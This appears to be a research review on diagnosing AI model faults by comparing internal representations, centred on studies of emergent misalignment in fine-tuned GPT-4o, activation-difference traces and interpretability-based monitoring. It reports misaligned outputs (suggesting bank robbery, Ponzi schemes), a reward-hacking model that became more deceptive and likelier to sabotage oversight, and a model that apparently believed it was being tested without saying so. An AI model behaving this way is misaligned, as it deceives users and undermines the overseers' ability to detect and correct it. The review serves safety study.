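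What an investigator may conclude depends on which comparisons match:

| | Outputs match | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Representations match** | There is nothing to explain on these inputs. Other inputs may still reveal a difference. | The cause is in the readout, or in activity that the recording or the measure missed. Test the later stages next. |
| **Representations differ** | The difference has no effect on these outputs, or the readouts compensate for it. It is not evidence of a fault. | The difference is a possible cause. Change it and see whether the output changes before blaming it. |

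Klabunde and colleagues point out that investigators can also use the link between outputs and representations to check measures of representational similarity. If two networks clearly behave differently and the last layer doesn't explain it, a measure that reports a near-perfect match at every layer has failed to detect a difference in their representations.

### How bad advice made GPT-4o malicious

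The most complete example of the procedure is *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing the model's activity before and after fine-tuning.

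They first reproduced the effect with bad advice. In each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different kinds of answer, and other copies on secure or insecure code. Then they gave each copy 44 unrelated prompts, and an automated grader counted the answers that showed malicious intent towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

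Copies of GPT-4o trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, unlike copies trained on correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

To compare the models' activity, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activity, and many are easier to interpret than single neurons. The one they trained on GPT-4o's middle layer had 2.1 million features. For each feature, they calculated

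change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

over the 44 prompts, and ranked the features by how much they had increased.

They kept the top 1,000 features and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the layer's activity at every token. For each promising feature, they used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. Ten features stood out because adding any of them to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting them from the fine-tuned copies made those copies less misaligned.

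The strongest of the ten features ranked tenth by how much it had increased. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's restrictions) that asked the model to play a character. Several of the others on the final list were related to sarcasm. None of the nine features that had increased more than the toxic persona feature made that list, so an investigator who looked only at the largest increases would have blamed the wrong features.

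Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits. This is plausible, and steering in both directions is much better evidence than the ranking alone.

Steering can show that a feature can control a behaviour, but not how much of the original change came through that feature, because the investigator chooses how strongly to steer. In GPT-2, for example, amplifying a few toxic neurons restored the model's toxicity, even though such neurons accounted for less than a quarter of the original reduction in toxicity.

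The toxic persona feature also doesn't explain everything the models did. Adding it produced more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors. Models trained on different subjects misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of their patterns.

The researchers further trained the copy that had learned from insecure code, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps left 0.5% misaligned. But after the full retraining, the copy retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the copy retrained on secure code. The health advice may have suppressed the malicious character without undoing what the model had learned about code. A remedy can therefore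 work even if no one has identified the cause and part of it remains.

### Traces of the training data

Wang and colleagues knew what the bad behaviour was and what data had produced it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked what an investigator could learn without knowing either. They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They had trained 20 themselves on false facts, such as bad rules for baking cakes, and took the other 13 from earlier studies. Of those 13, six were emergently misaligned, six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

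Minder and colleagues gave each fine-tuned model and its original version 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activity across the texts. They then identified the words that this average difference made more likely, and also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote. When they added it to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks.

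To avoid relying on their own impressions, the researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. Other agents saw only the models' ordinary answers. The agents could also send some prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and a second AI system graded their conclusions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent could use | Identified the general purpose | Scored at least 4 |
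|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the difference affected the outputs. As each fine-tuned model processed text, they replaced its activity in the direction of the difference with the original model's activity in that direction, and left the rest alone:

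new activity = P × original activity + (I − P) × fine-tuned activity

P keeps the part of the activity along the chosen direction, and I − P keeps the rest. If the original model's activity is (2, 5), the fine-tuned model's is (6, 7) and the direction is the first unit, the new activity is (2, 7).

In three models trained on false facts, this made each model worse at predicting its own training documents and made two of them better at predicting unrelated text. Swapping along directions taken from random pairs of the model's activations had almost no effect in most cases. The trace was therefore part of what the models had learned, and Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting. Every training document shared a theme, so a model could predict the documents better by keeping that theme constantly active.

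The traces are much weaker after broader training. Adding one piece of ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced them substantially. When the two kinds of text were equally common, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, although the models also learned the false facts less firmly. Training a model for general conversation left little or no trace. Finding no readable trace therefore doesn't show that training left the model unchanged, and success on these 33 models probably overstates how well the method would work on a commercial one.

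A trace is also only a clue to why a model gave a particular wrong answer. It may show that the model was trained on risky investments, but someone still has to test whether that training led to the answer.

### Differences that no output depends on

Some internal differences, such as rescaled or duplicated units, do not indicate a fault. A model's differences from people are not necessarily faults either. Sucholutsky and colleagues cite research in which models that were better at recognising objects often agreed less with human judgments.

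Any fine-tuning changes a model's activity, so investigators need a comparison that filters out harmless changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adapts Wang and colleagues' method by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same subject. If training on any medical advice activates a feature for medicine, the feature becomes more active in both models, and the comparison excludes it.

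Interventions also need a control, because a large change to a network's activations in almost any direction may change its answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares its interventions with similar ones in random directions. It also identifies the persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning. A direction found only in a misaligned model might describe the misalignment without having helped to cause it.

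Which differences are harmless depends on the task, and Mastrogiovanni (2026), in *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, makes this precise. He considers two robots that must meet a moving object. At second 4, robot A estimates that the object is 16 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second. At second 5, robot B estimates that it will arrive in 7 seconds. One robot represents distance and speed and the other represents time, but both can calculate an arrival time:

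robot A: 4 + 16/2 = 12

robot B: 5 + 7 = 12

The robots' representations have different forms, but this difference is harmless because they agree on the arrival time. (The numbers are illustrative.)

Suppose the object actually arrives at second 10. The robots' shared error doesn't matter if they only have to act at the same moment, but both fail if they have to catch the object. Comparing their estimates can't show whether both robots are right or both are late, because the difference between the estimates is zero either way.

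Mastrogiovanni's general condition is

Ω ⊆ E

where Ω contains all the combinations of representations that the comparison can't tell apart, and E contains those that lead to the same result in the task. When the condition holds, any remaining disagreement is harmless. When it fails, the robots need more information from the world. He proves that, for smooth systems, the number of extra measurements needed is at least the number of independent directions that affect the task but are invisible to the comparison. That number is zero for acting together and one for catching the object.

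This is a theory with two worked examples, not an experiment, but it identifies a real limit on diagnosis by comparison, which is that the reference system has to give the right answer. If two models make the same mistake for the same reason, comparing them won't reveal it, however detailed the recordings are.

### Causes that a comparison misses

The opposite error is to overlook a difference that matters. In the earlier example with a CKA of almost 1, all the information about b was in a unit with very little variance. Some measures discard such activity on purpose. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which Klabunde and colleagues describe, treats small variations as noise. It compares only the largest principal components, keeping enough of them to account for a set share of the variance, usually 99%. In the example, the unit that holds a accounts for 99.99% of the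 variance, so SVCCA would remove b before comparing the representations.

Averages can also hide a cause. A feature that rises by 2 on half of the prompts and falls by 2 on the other half has an average change of zero. Wang and colleagues' ranking would place it far below the top 1,000, so they would never steer it. The ranking also favours features that increase, but a model could misbehave because a restraining feature weakened. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* partly addresses this by selecting both the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each subject. A ranking also can't include features that the autoencoder failed to learn.

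Intervening on one representation at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose a model refuses a harmless request because it mistakes one word for a threat and another for an insult, and either mistake alone would make it refuse. An investigator who corrects each mistake separately would see the model refuse both times and wrongly conclude that neither matters. Finding the cause would require correcting both at once. An intervention that fails to change the output is therefore weaker evidence than one that succeeds.

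### Comparing systems while they learn

A trained network and an adult human differ in so many ways that it is hard to know which difference caused a particular mistake. In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) argue that researchers should compare systems as they learn, under conditions as similar as possible, which leaves fewer differences that could explain a mistake.

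Researchers taught people and six networks to sort images of invented three-dimensional objects into three categories. In each of six rounds, the learners saw the same 36 images with feedback, then classified 51 new images without it. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for adults' visual experience. The researchers analysed data from the seven people, out of 12, who started without knowing the categories and clearly learned them.

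By the end, people classified 75% of the new images correctly. Three older networks reached the same level at their best, and three newer ones averaged 83%. An investigator who looked only at these results might conclude that people and the older networks had learned in much the same way. Huber and colleagues also calculated a "generalisation lag":

lag = average of (accuracy on training images − accuracy on new images)

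The lag, averaged over the rounds in which a learner was still improving, was 0.002 for people and between 0.048 and 0.256 for the networks. People did about equally well on familiar and new images throughout, while the networks did better on the images they had trained on.

Huber and colleagues conclude that networks first learn details of the training images and only later form representations that work on new ones. Their results also fit a simpler account, that the networks were better than people at memorising but no slower to generalise. People and networks improved on new images at about the same rate, but networks reached 92% to 96% accuracy on the training images while people reached 79%. The study measured accuracy, not internal activity, so its results can't show which account is right. They do rule out some explanations of the lag between learning the training images and generalising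 to new ones, such as differences in feedback or in the number of labelled training images.

The same approach could help explain emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking a model's representations and behaviour throughout harmful fine-tuning, and doing the same for a model that receives harmless training. A change that appears only in the harmful run, and before the bad behaviour, would be a more likely cause than one found at the end of training. But an early change may still be a side effect, so the paper also proposes interventions to test which changes contribute to the behaviour.

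### Behavioural tests and internal monitors

Behavioural tests need no access to a model's activity, and they measure what people ultimately care about. They can also find some causes. For example, testing a network trained on red triangles with a blue one can show that it relies on colour. An engineer may then be able to improve the training images without knowing which layer is responsible.

The internal method also depends on behavioural tests. Wang and colleagues needed graded answers to tell which of their 1,000 features affected misalignment. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still came in the top 100. But they say they don't know how well such an approach could find the features that cause a behaviour nobody has noticed yet.

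The main weakness of behavioural tests is that they only catch behaviour that the chosen prompts bring out. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning of misalignment.

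However, the models trained on 5% incorrect data may never have gone on to misbehave, since the misaligned ones were separate models trained on worse data. A better example is a model the researchers had trained to cheat on coding problems. It also scored zero on the 44 prompts, but its toxic persona feature was more active, and other tests found it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. In that case, the internal signal indicated a real problem that the main behavioural test had missed.

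In Minder and colleagues' study, agents given activation differences did far better than agents limited to behaviour, but the advantage varied by model. Agents limited to behaviour did very well on the word-game models, whose outputs openly show that they are playing a game.

Developers increasingly want internal evidence because behaviour and written reasoning may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how networks work, but it now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months, including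 investigations into why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe a pattern of activity in words, and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Such a belief could lead a model to behave well in a test but not in ordinary use. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, even if they are false or hard to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts.

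Lindsey writes that Anthropic now bases some of the monitors it runs on models in use on tools of this kind, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that many monitoring techniques in general are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops.
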